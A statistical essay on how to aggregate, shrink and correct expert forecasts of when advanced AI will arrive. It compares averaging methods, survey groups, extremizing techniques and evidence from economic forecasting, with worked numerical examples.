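Most readers see only the HLMI figure. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Someone who shrinks toward the best-known number is therefore using the wording that gives the earlier date, probably without knowing about the other one.

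An estimate of what an expert thinks should be shrunk toward the average of people who answered the same question. This rule doesn't help predict when the technology will arrive, because if HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same event, the average answer to at least one of them is wrong by decades.

### Mean, median or geometric mean of odds

To get a group forecast, an analyst merges hundreds of respondents' probability curves into one. The usual method is to average everyone's probability that the milestone arrives by a given year, such as 2050, and repeat this for every year. The median method uses the middle probability instead of the average. To use the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all N people together, takes the Nth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

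Suppose three experts put the chance of reaching a milestone by some year at 2%, 10% and 60%. In the second row of the table, the most doubtful expert says 0.02% instead of 2%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 60% | 24% | 10% | 13% |
| 0.02%, 10%, 60% | 23% | 10% | 3% |

The mean and median hardly change when the doubtful expert's forecast falls a hundredfold to 0.02%, but the geometric mean of odds falls by three-quarters. This sensitivity is an advantage only if the expert has good grounds for the lower forecast. Adamczewski thinks the method is advisable only if extreme forecasts deserve to be taken at face value, and he worries that many are overconfident.

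The choice also depends on how the reader measures error. As derived earlier for squared error, the Brier score of the mean probability is lower than the experts' average score by the variance of their forecasts, whatever happens. The geometric mean of odds has a matching guarantee for the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. For forecasts of 2%, 10% and 60%, its score is 0.21 better than the experts' average whether or not the milestone arrives. The median has no such guarantee. If three experts forecast 5, 5 and 30 years and the milestone takes 30, the median's squared error is 6.7 squared doublings, while the experts' squared errors average 4.5.

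The geometric mean of odds doesn't work on the raw 2023 data, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the group's probability zero. An analyst can avoid this by raising very low probabilities to a floor and lowering very high ones to a ceiling. Adamczewski found that with limits of about 10% and 90%, the result roughly matches the ordinary mean. Using the mean is therefore like treating a 1% forecast as 10%, which he considers extreme for a survey that asked people about 10% and 90%.

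His own reanalysis uses the median, pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, and fits curves that pass exactly through each person's three points. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The mean of probabilities had given 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the HLMI answers alone. For FAOL, the mean did not reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents gave low probabilities even for the distant future.

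Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability at each year or the median year at each probability. He has moderate confidence in pooling the two questions and high confidence in the better-fitting curves.

The pooling explains most of the move from 2047 to 2073. When he kept the two questions apart, his method gave median years very similar to the original ones. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the mean of probabilities, using the median of each parameter of the fitted curves instead. The even-odds year stayed close to 2060 with either method, but the steepness of the curve changed. The method of averaging therefore matters less for an even-odds date than for the chance of an early or very late arrival.

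Those early chances can matter a lot to a planner. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the mean chance of FAOL within 20 years was 12.3% and the median was 2%. Suppose an expert says 30%, and a reader moves that forecast halfway toward the group estimate on the log-odds scale. The result is 20% if the reader uses the mean and 9% if the reader uses the median.

### Researchers, superforecasters, laboratory staff and the public

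Different groups also give different dates, but fair comparisons are rare because the groups have seldom answered the same question at the same time. One exception is the April and May 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which both experts and superforecasters forecast when AGI would arrive. For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters.

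For an expert who forecasts 10 years, the choice between these two groups makes little difference. At w = 0.5, the shrunken forecast is 15.5 years using the experts' date as the target and 14.5 years using the superforecasters'.

Both dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, so the unconditional dates for a 50% chance are later. On the same condition, the experts' median date for a 75% chance was 2065. The median expert thought the condition was 80% likely to be met, so an unconditional 50% chance requires a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, which puts the experts' unconditional date at around 2057.

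The groups differed more over software. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Counting from 2026, the public expected to wait more than five times as long as the superforecasters did. But the three groups almost agreed about the end of 2026, when they expected AI to manage tasks of 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours respectively, so the choice of group matters more for distant milestones.

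Groups with the same label can give very different forecasts. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of superforecasters who used the same definition of AGI. Those in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave about the same chance by 2029. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain some of this gap, and differences in who chose to join each group may also explain some of it.

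Selection affects every group in some way. Leaders of AI companies see unreleased systems, but they also gain from optimism. Published researchers understand the technology, but nobody chose them for their skill at forecasting. The 80,000 Hours review puts some weight on every group.

Staff at AI companies are a good test of how much selection can shift a group's average forecast. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with US adults. The samples were 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Staff know more about current systems, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply for a job at an AI company.

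These percentages are shares of people who expect the discovery, not probabilities that a reader can shrink toward. If every employee thought the discovery 60% likely, all of them might say they expected it, and the figure would be 100%. The figures still suggest that the median employee expects the discovery by 2030 and the median adult expects it later.

Sacher and colleagues also asked people about their own jobs. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work. Both groups could be right because, despite the similar wording, they were forecasting different events. For example, a programmer was forecasting the automation of programming, and a plumber the automation of plumbing.

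The AI Futures Project, a small research group that regularly publishes AI forecasts, expects much faster progress than the panel does. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

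| Group | When asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Even odds by 2047 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, recognised by most panelists before 2100 | Median date 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for panel experts | Median date 2047 |
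| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The gap between 2050 and 2028 reflects differences in definition and timing as well as disagreement between the groups. The panel's definition requires commercial release, a limit on cost and recognition by a majority of panelists, any of which could delay the date. Its members also answered six months earlier. In between, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues name that estimate as the biggest reason for changing their forecast. In August, even the member of their team who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A group average can go out of date within months, and shrinking a well-informed expert's forecast toward it then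 makes the forecast less current.

### A separate target for each expert

If experts' answers depend on who they are and how the survey asked them, an analyst can give each expert a different target. Morris and Lysy describe the standard method: regress the observations on the known characteristics, then shrink each one toward its own predicted value. The retained share becomes

w = 1 − (k − r − 2)/S

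where r is the number of coefficients in the regression, including the constant, and S is now the sum of squared distances from the predictions, divided by the noise variance. With a constant and nothing else, r is 1 and the formula is the ordinary James–Stein one. Each added characteristic costs one degree of freedom, which is trivial with hundreds of respondents.

Targets that predict experts' opinions better justify stronger shrinkage. Suppose opinions and noise each have a variance of 1, so that w, the retained share, is 0.5. If experts' characteristics explain half of the variance in their opinions, those opinions have a variance of 0.5 around the new targets, and w falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one-third.

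Zhang and colleagues ran regressions of this kind on 289 respondents to the 2019 survey, predicting the natural logarithm of the wait for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence. They defined this as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Researchers with a first degree from Asia gave waits nearly 40% shorter than those with one from North America. In the model with only personal characteristics, the predicted wait was about 67 years for a man with a North American degree (with career length set to zero on the model's scale) and a little over 40 for a similar man with an Asian degree. At w = 0.5, an answer of 7 years becomes about 22 years for the man with the North American degree and 17 for the man with the Asian degree.

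Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their results would remain significant under Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard for studies that test many variables at once. The regional difference is more credible than that suggests, because Grace and colleagues report it in all three AI Impacts surveys. Other coefficients are too imprecise to be much use. Having a paper at the 2018 NeurIPS conference appears to multiply the wait by 2.3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 26. Building targets from every coefficient in the model would add noise to the forecasts, when shrinking is meant to reduce noise.

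The choice of target also determines which differences remain after shrinking. Shrinking researchers' forecasts toward their own region's average leaves the gap between regions unchanged, which amounts to a w of 1 for disagreements between regions. That makes sense for studying opinions. But for forecasting a single date, it means taking each region's average at face value for its own members, even though the milestone will arrive at the same time for everyone.

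The form of the question calls for different treatment, because the survey assigned it at random and the gap it causes can't reflect knowledge. The reader should remove that gap:

adjusted forecast = common target × (answer / average for that form)^w

In the 2023 survey, the average was 17 years for people who gave years and 24 years for both question forms combined. An answer of 7 years is therefore less unusual for someone asked to give years than it looks beside the combined average. Adjusting for the form at w = 0.5 turns it into 24 × (7/17)^0.5, or 15.4 years, while shrinking it directly toward 24 would give 13.0. The adjustment treats people fairly whichever form they answered, but nobody knows whether 17, 34 (the other form's average) or something between them is the most accurate average.

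### Several targets, weighted by fit

A reader who can't choose between targets may be able to use several. Shrinkage gains little when the target is badly chosen, a familiar problem that George (1987) starts from in *Multiple Shrinkage Generalizations of the James-Stein Estimator*. George (1986), in *Minimax Multiple Shrinkage Estimation*, constructed estimators that can shrink toward any number of targets without losing the James–Stein guarantee on total error. *Simultaneous Estimation of Classified Means* describes each of these estimators as a weighted average of ordinary shrinkage estimates, one for each target, with weights that adapt to the data. They suit cases where the prior information is vague or conflicting.

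A simplified version for one answer shows how the weights work. Suppose the target is either 20 or 70 years, both equally plausible beforehand, and experts' answers vary around the right one with a variance of 1.87 squared doublings. The weight on each target is proportional to

prior weight × exp(−distance² / (2 × 1.87))

where the distance runs from the answer to the target, in doublings. An answer of 7 years is 1.5 doublings from 20 and 3.3 from 70, so the target of 20 gets 91% of the weight. At w = 0.5 the two shrunken forecasts are 11.8 and 22.1 years, and their weighted average on the log scale is 12.5. An answer of 50 years is closer to 70, which gets 60% of the weight, and the combined forecast is 46 years.

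Forecasts at both ends of the range therefore move less than they would toward a single target between them. The method suits a population that really contains two schools of thought. *Predictive Density Estimation for Multiple Regression* extends it beyond simple averages, shrinking toward whichever regression model the data support most.

This method is weak for AI forecasts because it measures fit by closeness to the experts' answers. If the analyst applied it to all the HLMI answers together, the target of 20 years would get practically all the weight because the answers centre on 20, which would be circular. A target of 5 years would fit badly even if it turned out to be right. Weights that measure accuracy have to come from the outcomes of earlier forecasts, which exist for short-term milestones but not for HLMI.

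### A trend as the target

An outside target avoids this circularity. A common choice is based on METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a human expert needs) that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. An analyst extends the trend to the date when the tasks are long enough to count as the milestone.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had used the trend in time horizons to forecast an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. They came to see "huge weaknesses" in this method. It is unclear what time horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate. They added trends in revenue and in how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

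By November, the group had extrapolated more trends, which produced more targets for a superhuman AI researcher, ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest was about 3 months away and the latest about 19, a factor of six. If an expert forecasts 5 years and the reader sets w to 0.5, the result is 13 months with the earliest target and 34 months with the latest. A log scale magnifies such differences when a milestone is close, so plain years may then be more sensible.

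An outside target also changes the algebra of averaging. Write τ for the target, and as before m for the experts' mean, V for their variance and T for the outcome. The average squared error becomes

(τ + w(m − τ) − T)² + w²V

Now w affects both terms, because shrinking the forecasts reduces the scatter among the experts and also moves their average toward the trend. Suppose the trend gives 2 years, the experts' mean is 16 years, V is 1 squared doubling and the milestone takes 8 years. The average squared error is 4 using the trend alone, 2 taking the experts at face value, and lowest, at 0.4, when w is 0.6. Averaging the experts first and then moving that average a third of the way to the trend, measured in doublings, would have given no error. Using one w both to reduce the scatter and to move the average is therefore a compromise, and it is better to do the two separately.

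Trends aren't independent of expert opinion either. Many forecasters already look at METR's charts, and some measures of how much AI helps programmers come from programmers' own reports. If a trend matches a panel's forecast, both may be based on the same evidence.

### The objection that choosing the group decides the answer

A sceptic could say that this merely replaces one arbitrary number with another. People who expect AGI soon will pick the AI Futures Project as the target, others will pick the panel, and shrinking toward their chosen target will make what they already believed look more respectable.

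The objection is strong when w is low. Suppose that all the groups had forecast the same milestone, and that an expert says 10 years. The panel's experts forecast 24 years, and the middle of the AI Futures Project's range is about one year. At w = 0.5, the shrunken forecast is 15.5 years with the panel as the target and 3.2 with the Project. At w = 0.8, the results are 11.9 and 6.3 years. So even when we keep four-fifths of the expert's disagreement with the group, the choice of group alone changes the forecast by a factor of almost two.

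One reply is to put a prior over the targets, as George's estimators do, and state the weights. If a reader gives the panel a weight of 80% and the Project 20%, the combined target on the log scale is 12.7 years, and the expert's forecast moves from 10 years to 11.3. With equal weights, the target is 4.9 years and the forecast moves to 7.0. A critic can then see exactly what they disagree about and calculate how much it changes the forecast. Fixing the weights before looking at the expert's answer also makes it harder to choose a target that gives a welcome result.

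Weights can be poorly chosen even when they are disclosed. Even equal weighting isn't neutral, because it depends on how the reader divides people into groups. If the reader counts the panel's experts and superforecasters as two groups and the Project as a third, the panel gets two-thirds of the total weight instead of half. Similarly, when groups share members or read the same evidence, counting each group in full exaggerates the support for their common view.

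Averaging the targets can also hide the disagreement that made the choice difficult. No group in this example expects the milestone in 4.9 years. It may be better for a planner to keep the two shrunken forecasts separate, with an 80% weight on 15.5 years and a 20% weight on 3.2, and ask whether a decision would make sense under both. A training programme that takes two years to set up probably would, but a law that comes into force in ten years would not, so whoever drafts it has to defend a choice of group.

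## Errors the whole group shares, and when to move the average itself

Even a well-chosen group average can be off by decades if the members of the group all make the same mistake. Shrinking individual forecasts toward the average does not correct that mistake. A reader has to move the average itself to do that.

### How little the hundredth expert adds

A simple model splits each forecast into three parts:

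forecast = outcome + shared error + individual error

Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 10 years and the individual errors, which are independent of each other, have a standard deviation of 20 years. Variances add, so one expert's typical (root-mean-square) error is √(10² + 20²), or about 22.4 years. Averaging N experts divides the individual variance by N but leaves the shared variance unchanged.

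| Number of experts | Typical error of their mean, in years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 |

Replacing one expert's forecast with the mean of 100 cuts the typical error by more than half, but adding another 900 experts reduces it by only about two months more. If the errors were independent, the typical error of the mean of 100 would be only 2.2 years.

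Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Here the correlation between any two experts' errors is 100/500, or 0.2, so a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.2, or five, independent experts.

The spread of the answers does not reveal the shared error. An analyst with 100 forecasts and a standard deviation of 20 years would calculate a standard error of 2 years for their mean and report a 95% interval of about 4 years either side. If the errors are normally distributed, that interval would contain the outcome only about 30% of the time. The shared error can be observed only once outcomes are known, and each outcome provides just one observation of it.

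### Common evidence, common comparisons and imitation

People who have read the same evidence tend to make the same errors. If a widely read chart overstates the pace of progress, everyone who relies on it will give dates that are too early. Experts may also reason from the same historical case. Those who compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories, will tend to give late dates, and all of them will be wrong if the comparison is poor.

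Imitation can spread one person's error to the whole group. Suppose all 100 experts in the model above move their forecasts halfway toward a prominent colleague's. Every forecast then includes half of that colleague's individual error, and the typical error of the mean rises from 10.2 years to 14.2. The forecasts also move closer together, which makes the panel look more reliable even though it has become less reliable.

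*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* describes an experiment in which 144 people could reconsider their answers to factual questions after seeing other people's answers or the average. Even this mild influence undermined the crowd's accuracy. Professionals may be less prone to such influence, since Giacomini, Skreta and Turen (2022) found no support for herding among about 75 forecasters of US inflation between 2007 and 2014.

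A survey can detect some kinds of shared error before any outcome is known. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose asking respondents for their own best estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's estimates.

For example, suppose every expert has seen a published trend that points to 20 years, and each also has private evidence, which averages 10 years across the panel. If they weight the two equally, their answers average 15 years. Each expert then guesses the average of the others' answers, assuming that colleagues also used the trend and that their private evidence points to the expert's own best estimate. These guesses average 17.5 years, halfway between 20 and 15. The average answer is 2.5 years earlier than the average guess, which suggests that the private evidence points earlier than the answers do and that the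 shared trend is pulling the average later.

Palley and Soll call their correction pivoting. A cautious version moves the average by the size of the gap, from 15 years to 12.5. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a more aggressive correction for panels with no past data. Moving the average by twice the gap would give 10 years, which matches the private evidence. Pivoting can't help if the private evidence is also misleading, but it needs only one extra question.

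### Why an average probability can be too cautious

Pivoting moves an average away from what everyone already knew. Forecasters working with probabilities often make a similar adjustment, called *extremizing*, usually by pushing an average probability closer to 0% or 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations for why this helps.

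Averaging probabilities can pull the group estimate toward 50%, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1. One expert says 95%, while random error leads a second to multiply the odds by five and a third to divide them by five. Their probabilities are 95%, 99% and 79%, and the mean is 91%. The two errors change the odds by the same factor, but one lowers the probability by 16 points and the other raises it by only 4. The median and the geometric mean of odds both still give 95%, so they need no correction for this effect.

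The other explanation is that careful forecasters stay closer to 50% because each has seen only part of the evidence. The group as a whole has seen more, so the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all too cautious. Random error doesn't distort the median in this way, so any excess caution in the median suggests that the evidence is spread across the group.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates scattered evidence with a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip land heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster correctly puts the odds that the coin is two-headed at 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3.

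If both forecasters saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, the evidence multiplies to odds of 4 to 1, and the best forecast is 4/5. Both forecasts are 2/3 in either case, so the correct adjustment depends on how the forecasters got their information. Averaging them can't give 4/5, because an average never falls outside the range of the forecasts.

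### Moving an average date outward

A date has no equivalent of 0% or 100% to move toward. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, therefore define extremizing as moving away from the least informed forecast, which is the long-run average of the outcomes:

adjusted average = starting point + α × (average − starting point)

An α above 1 moves the average outward, and an α below 1 shrinks it.

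Suppose that without special knowledge, everyone would say a milestone is 20 years away. One expert learns of a hardware advance that brings it 4 years closer and says 16. Another learns of an unrelated software advance that brings it 6 years closer and says 14. Their average is 15, but someone who knew about both advances would say 10. So α should be 2 here, because 20 + 2 × (15 − 20) = 10. If both experts had heard only about the hardware advance, both would have said 16, and α should be 1.

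This is a general problem with averaging. Satopää and Ungar call a forecaster reliable if outcomes average X whenever the forecaster says X. They prove that any weighted average of differing reliable forecasts is unreliable and too close to the starting point.

In their simulations, adjusting the average helped much more when the forecasters' information overlapped less. Five forecasters each knew between 12% and 20% of what determined the outcome. When their knowledge didn't overlap, the best α was 5.0, and adjusting the average cut its squared error from 0.72 to 0.20. When all five had most of their knowledge in common, the best α was only 1.3, and the error fell from 0.83 to 0.78.

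They also tested the method on real data, using statistical models in place of people to predict the strength of concrete. For two models with no measurements in common, α was 1.70, and extremizing reduced the squared error from 156 to 133. For two models that shared half their measurements, α was 1.44 and the error fell from 177 to 170.

All these values of α came from cases with known outcomes. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives a value for use without such data. It holds up reasonably well however the experts' information overlaps, provided that each additional expert adds less than the one before. The value approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large groups. With five experts, averaging guarantees 34% of the improvement over the starting point that someone with all their information could achieve, and extremizing guarantees 41%.

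The guarantee requires a known starting point, and AI dates lack one. Neyman and Roughgarden show that without it, no method can do much better than a plain average. The 2023 survey's combined forecast for HLMI was 24 years. Extremizing with an α of 1.73 on a log scale moves that forecast to 14 years if an uninformed person would have said 50, and to 34 years if they would have said 15. There is no record of past HLMI arrivals to settle which starting point is right, so we can't tell whether extremizing should make the date earlier or later.

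Questions are easier when many similar questions have already resolved. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested several aggregation methods on 899 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, 36% of which had resolved "yes". All the aggregates in the table give recent forecasts more weight.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always forecasting 36% | 0.230 |
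| Mean probability | 0.122 |
| Median probability | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 |
| The same, moved away from 50% | 0.111 |
| The same, moved away from 36% | 0.106 |

Both extremized versions used Neyman and Roughgarden's formula for α, so Sevilla didn't tune α to these questions. The best score did depend on hindsight, because it used the share of questions that resolved "yes" (36%), which nobody knew in advance. Sevilla found signs that this share had been fairly stable over time. If so, forecasters could have estimated it from earlier questions.

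### Economists who overreact and a consensus that lags

Economic forecasting offers the best evidence that individuals and averages can need opposite corrections. The standard test looks at what happens after forecasters change their minds:

outcome − new forecast = constant + β × (new forecast − old forecast)

If β is positive, forecasters didn't move far enough. A negative β means they moved too far.

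In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2010), Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied this test to professional forecasters' average forecast of US inflation from 1969 to 2010. They estimated β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When the average forecast rose by 1 percentage point, inflation exceeded the new forecast by 1.23 points on average, so the group had moved only about 45% as far as it should have. In the 2015 published version, they also pooled 13 economic variables and found an average β of about 0.7.

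The average can lag even when every forecaster is rational. Suppose each one sees a noisy signal of the news and sensibly moves only 45% of the way toward it. Averaging cancels the noise but not the caution, so the average also moves only 45% of the way. The remaining 55% appears later as an error, which gives a β of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Forecasters who dislike changing their predictions would produce the same pattern, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko acknowledge.

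Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the test on both average and individual forecasts, using 22 series from two US surveys with around 40 forecasters each. β was positive for the average forecast in 17 of the 22 series and negative for individual forecasts in 14.

| Variable | β for the average | β for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
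| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| State and local government consumption | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

For nominal GDP, a reader should keep only 78% of a change in an individual's forecast, but should increase a change in the average forecast by 56%. This pattern doesn't hold for every variable, since individuals also moved too little on unemployment, and the average moved too far on federal government consumption.

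Careless answers could explain part of the negative β for individuals. If someone's new forecast is too high by accident, the upward revision is larger and the outcome falls further below the forecast. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions at one forecasting horizon with errors at another, and still found strong overreaction.

An example shows how both corrections can be right at once. A panel has been forecasting that a milestone is 30 years away. New evidence then shows the true figure, which was equally likely beforehand to be 22 or 38 years. Each expert sees only part of the evidence and moves their forecast 4 years in the right direction, but their mood also shifts it 8 years up or down.

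For individuals, the covariance between the revision and the true change is 4 × 8 = 32, and the variance of the revisions is 4² + 8² = 80. The slope is 32/80, so a reader who hears from one expert should keep 40% of the revision. If that expert moves from 30 years to 18, the best straight-line estimate is 25.2 years. In the average of a large panel, the moods cancel, so the forecast moves by 4 years when the true change is 8. A reader who sees the panel's forecast move from 30 years to 26 should double the change and forecast 22.

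Doubling is right only for the average, because doubling a single expert's revision would also magnify that expert's mood. Averaging removes the noise, and moving the average outward restores the information that the experts' caution held back. The outward move is still needed when individual forecasts are noisy, since *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) shows that, under mild conditions, averages waste information even when the forecasts contain random error and the group is very large.

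The practical gains can be small. *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation* (Crowe, 2010) found that a simple adjustment of this kind reduced the errors of average growth forecasts across a range of countries by 5%.

### Correcting an average with an intercept and a slope

If a panel has forecast many things that have since happened, an analyst can estimate a correction directly by regressing the outcomes on the average forecasts:

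outcome = a + b × average forecast

The intercept, a, corrects a constant bias when b is 1. The slope, b, corrects the spread. If b is above 1, the panel's forecasts for different milestones are too close together and should move outward. If b is below 1, they are too far apart. This regression differs from the pooled regression on individual deviations, whose slope was always zero, because each milestone contributes a single row.

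Suppose a panel forecast that three milestones would take 4, 8 and 16 years. The table shows three possible sets of outcomes and what each would imply for a new forecast of 20 years. The regression uses base-2 logarithms of years.

| Actual waits, in years | a | b | A forecast of 20 years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 8 | −1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2, 8 and 32 | −3 | 2 | 50 |
| 5.7, 8 and 11.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 12.6 |

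In the first row, every milestone arrived in half the expected time, so the correction halves the new forecast. In the second, the panel got the middle milestone right but underestimated the differences between milestones. The correction therefore shortens short forecasts and lengthens long ones, raising a 20-year forecast to 50 years.

Real data rarely fit a line this well, and a regression on the level of the forecasts can miss a problem that a regression on revisions detects. When Coibion and Gorodnichenko regressed the errors of the average inflation forecast on the forecast itself, neither the intercept nor the slope differed significantly from zero, so there was no clear evidence against a = 0 and b = 1 in the regression of outcomes on forecasts. When they regressed the same errors on forecast revisions, β was 1.23.

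A constant bias can last a long time. In Bordalo and colleagues' data, average forecasts of the ten-year Treasury rate between 1992 and 2016 were about half a percentage point too high. They think this is probably because rates fell for decades while forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend. Subtracting half a point would have improved the forecasts on average over that period. If rates had then begun to rise, the same correction would have lowered forecasts that were already too low.

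The regression also needs a representative sample of outcomes, and milestones that have already arrived are skewed toward early arrivals. Suppose a panel correctly gives each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10. After 3 years, about ten will have arrived, all at least 7 years before the panel's median date. An analyst who studied only those ten would conclude that the panel's dates were far too late, even though its probabilities were correct. Checking the probabilities for a fixed date against all 100 milestones avoids this error, because the panel predicted about ten arrivals within 3 years.

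### Should AI dates move earlier?

Many past forecasts of AI progress turned out to be too late, which may seem a reason to move current ones earlier. The economic evidence gives a reason to expect such a bias. If an average adjusts too slowly to news, and most news is of faster progress than expected, the average will be too late year after year.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could be an example. Its experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale over about nine months. Applying the β of 0.7 from economics would raise the forecast another 0.14, to 8.20. But that β comes mostly from forecasts of the coming year, and nobody has estimated one for forecasts of AI in 2040.

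The size of any correction is hard to estimate because AI milestones don't provide independent evidence. One advance in language models can bring forward milestones in coding, translation and mathematics together. Suppose an analyst has 25 resolved milestones that arrived, on average, in half the forecast time, and the errors have a standard deviation of one doubling around that average. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the estimated bias is 0.2 doublings. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the 25 milestones provide only about as much information as two independent ones. The standard error is then 0.72 doublings, and even a thousand such milestones would only reduce it to 0.71.

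The estimated bias can itself be shrunk toward zero. Suppose that, before looking at the outcomes, the analyst expects a panel's lasting biases to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a doubling. The share of the estimated bias to correct is then

0.5² / (0.5² + standard error²)

The share of the bias to correct is 86% with independent errors and 32% with correlated ones. For the HLMI forecast of 24 years from 2023, correcting the whole bias would give 12 years, or 2035. Correcting 86% of it gives 13 years, and correcting 32% gives 19, or about 2042.

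Even the smaller correction assumes that forecasters are still making the same mistake. In 2022, a panel might say a milestone is 20 years away when it is really 10 years away. If its members learn from their error and correctly say 6 years in 2026, a reader who still halves their forecasts will predict 3 years, half the true time.

Forecasters can catch up quickly after a shock that everybody notices. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that, shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, professional forecasts no longer lagged much. The release of ChatGPT may have had a similar effect on AI forecasters, so errors in forecasts from before late 2022 are weak evidence about today's forecasts. Using only recent forecasts would help, but it would leave fewer outcomes, all of them short-term.

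Short-term outcomes may also be a poor guide to HLMI. Most concern narrow tasks or test scores, while HLMI covers every task, including physical ones. Progress could be faster than expected on the narrow tasks and slower than expected toward HLMI. Extrapolating to longer forecasts also magnifies any error in the slope. Suppose an analyst estimates a slope of 1, with a standard error of 0.3, from forecasts centred on 3 years. A forecast of 24 years is three doublings away, so the uncertainty in the slope alone adds 0.9 doublings, or almost a factor of two in either direction.

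The evidence that AI dates should move earlier is therefore stronger than the evidence for how far to move them. A modest correction is reasonable for a forecast made before late 2022 about a milestone similar to those already reached. The case is much weaker for a 2026 forecast of HLMI by people who have already moved their dates earlier. Halving their predicted wait because older forecasts were twice too long would probably count the same news twice.

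## How face-value, averaged and shrunken forecasts have scored

Some forecasts of AI milestones have come due, so part of this reasoning can be checked against results. Most published evaluations score only a group's median forecast. Few score individual members' forecasts, and even fewer score individual forecasts shrunk partway toward the median.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts for 32 narrow tasks in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning the World Series of Poker. The survey had asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could manage it in less than a year if it chose to. To allow for that year, Levermore compared what AI had achieved six and a half years after the survey with the forecasts for five and a half years. He judged that AI had managed 10 of the 32 tasks by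 February 2023, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15. The experts' median answers implied about 9.

Those median answers earned a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* first gave 0.19, which he later corrected. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Levermore rounded most probabilities down, which he thinks was unfair to the experts. For example, a task with a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 10 counted as 10%.

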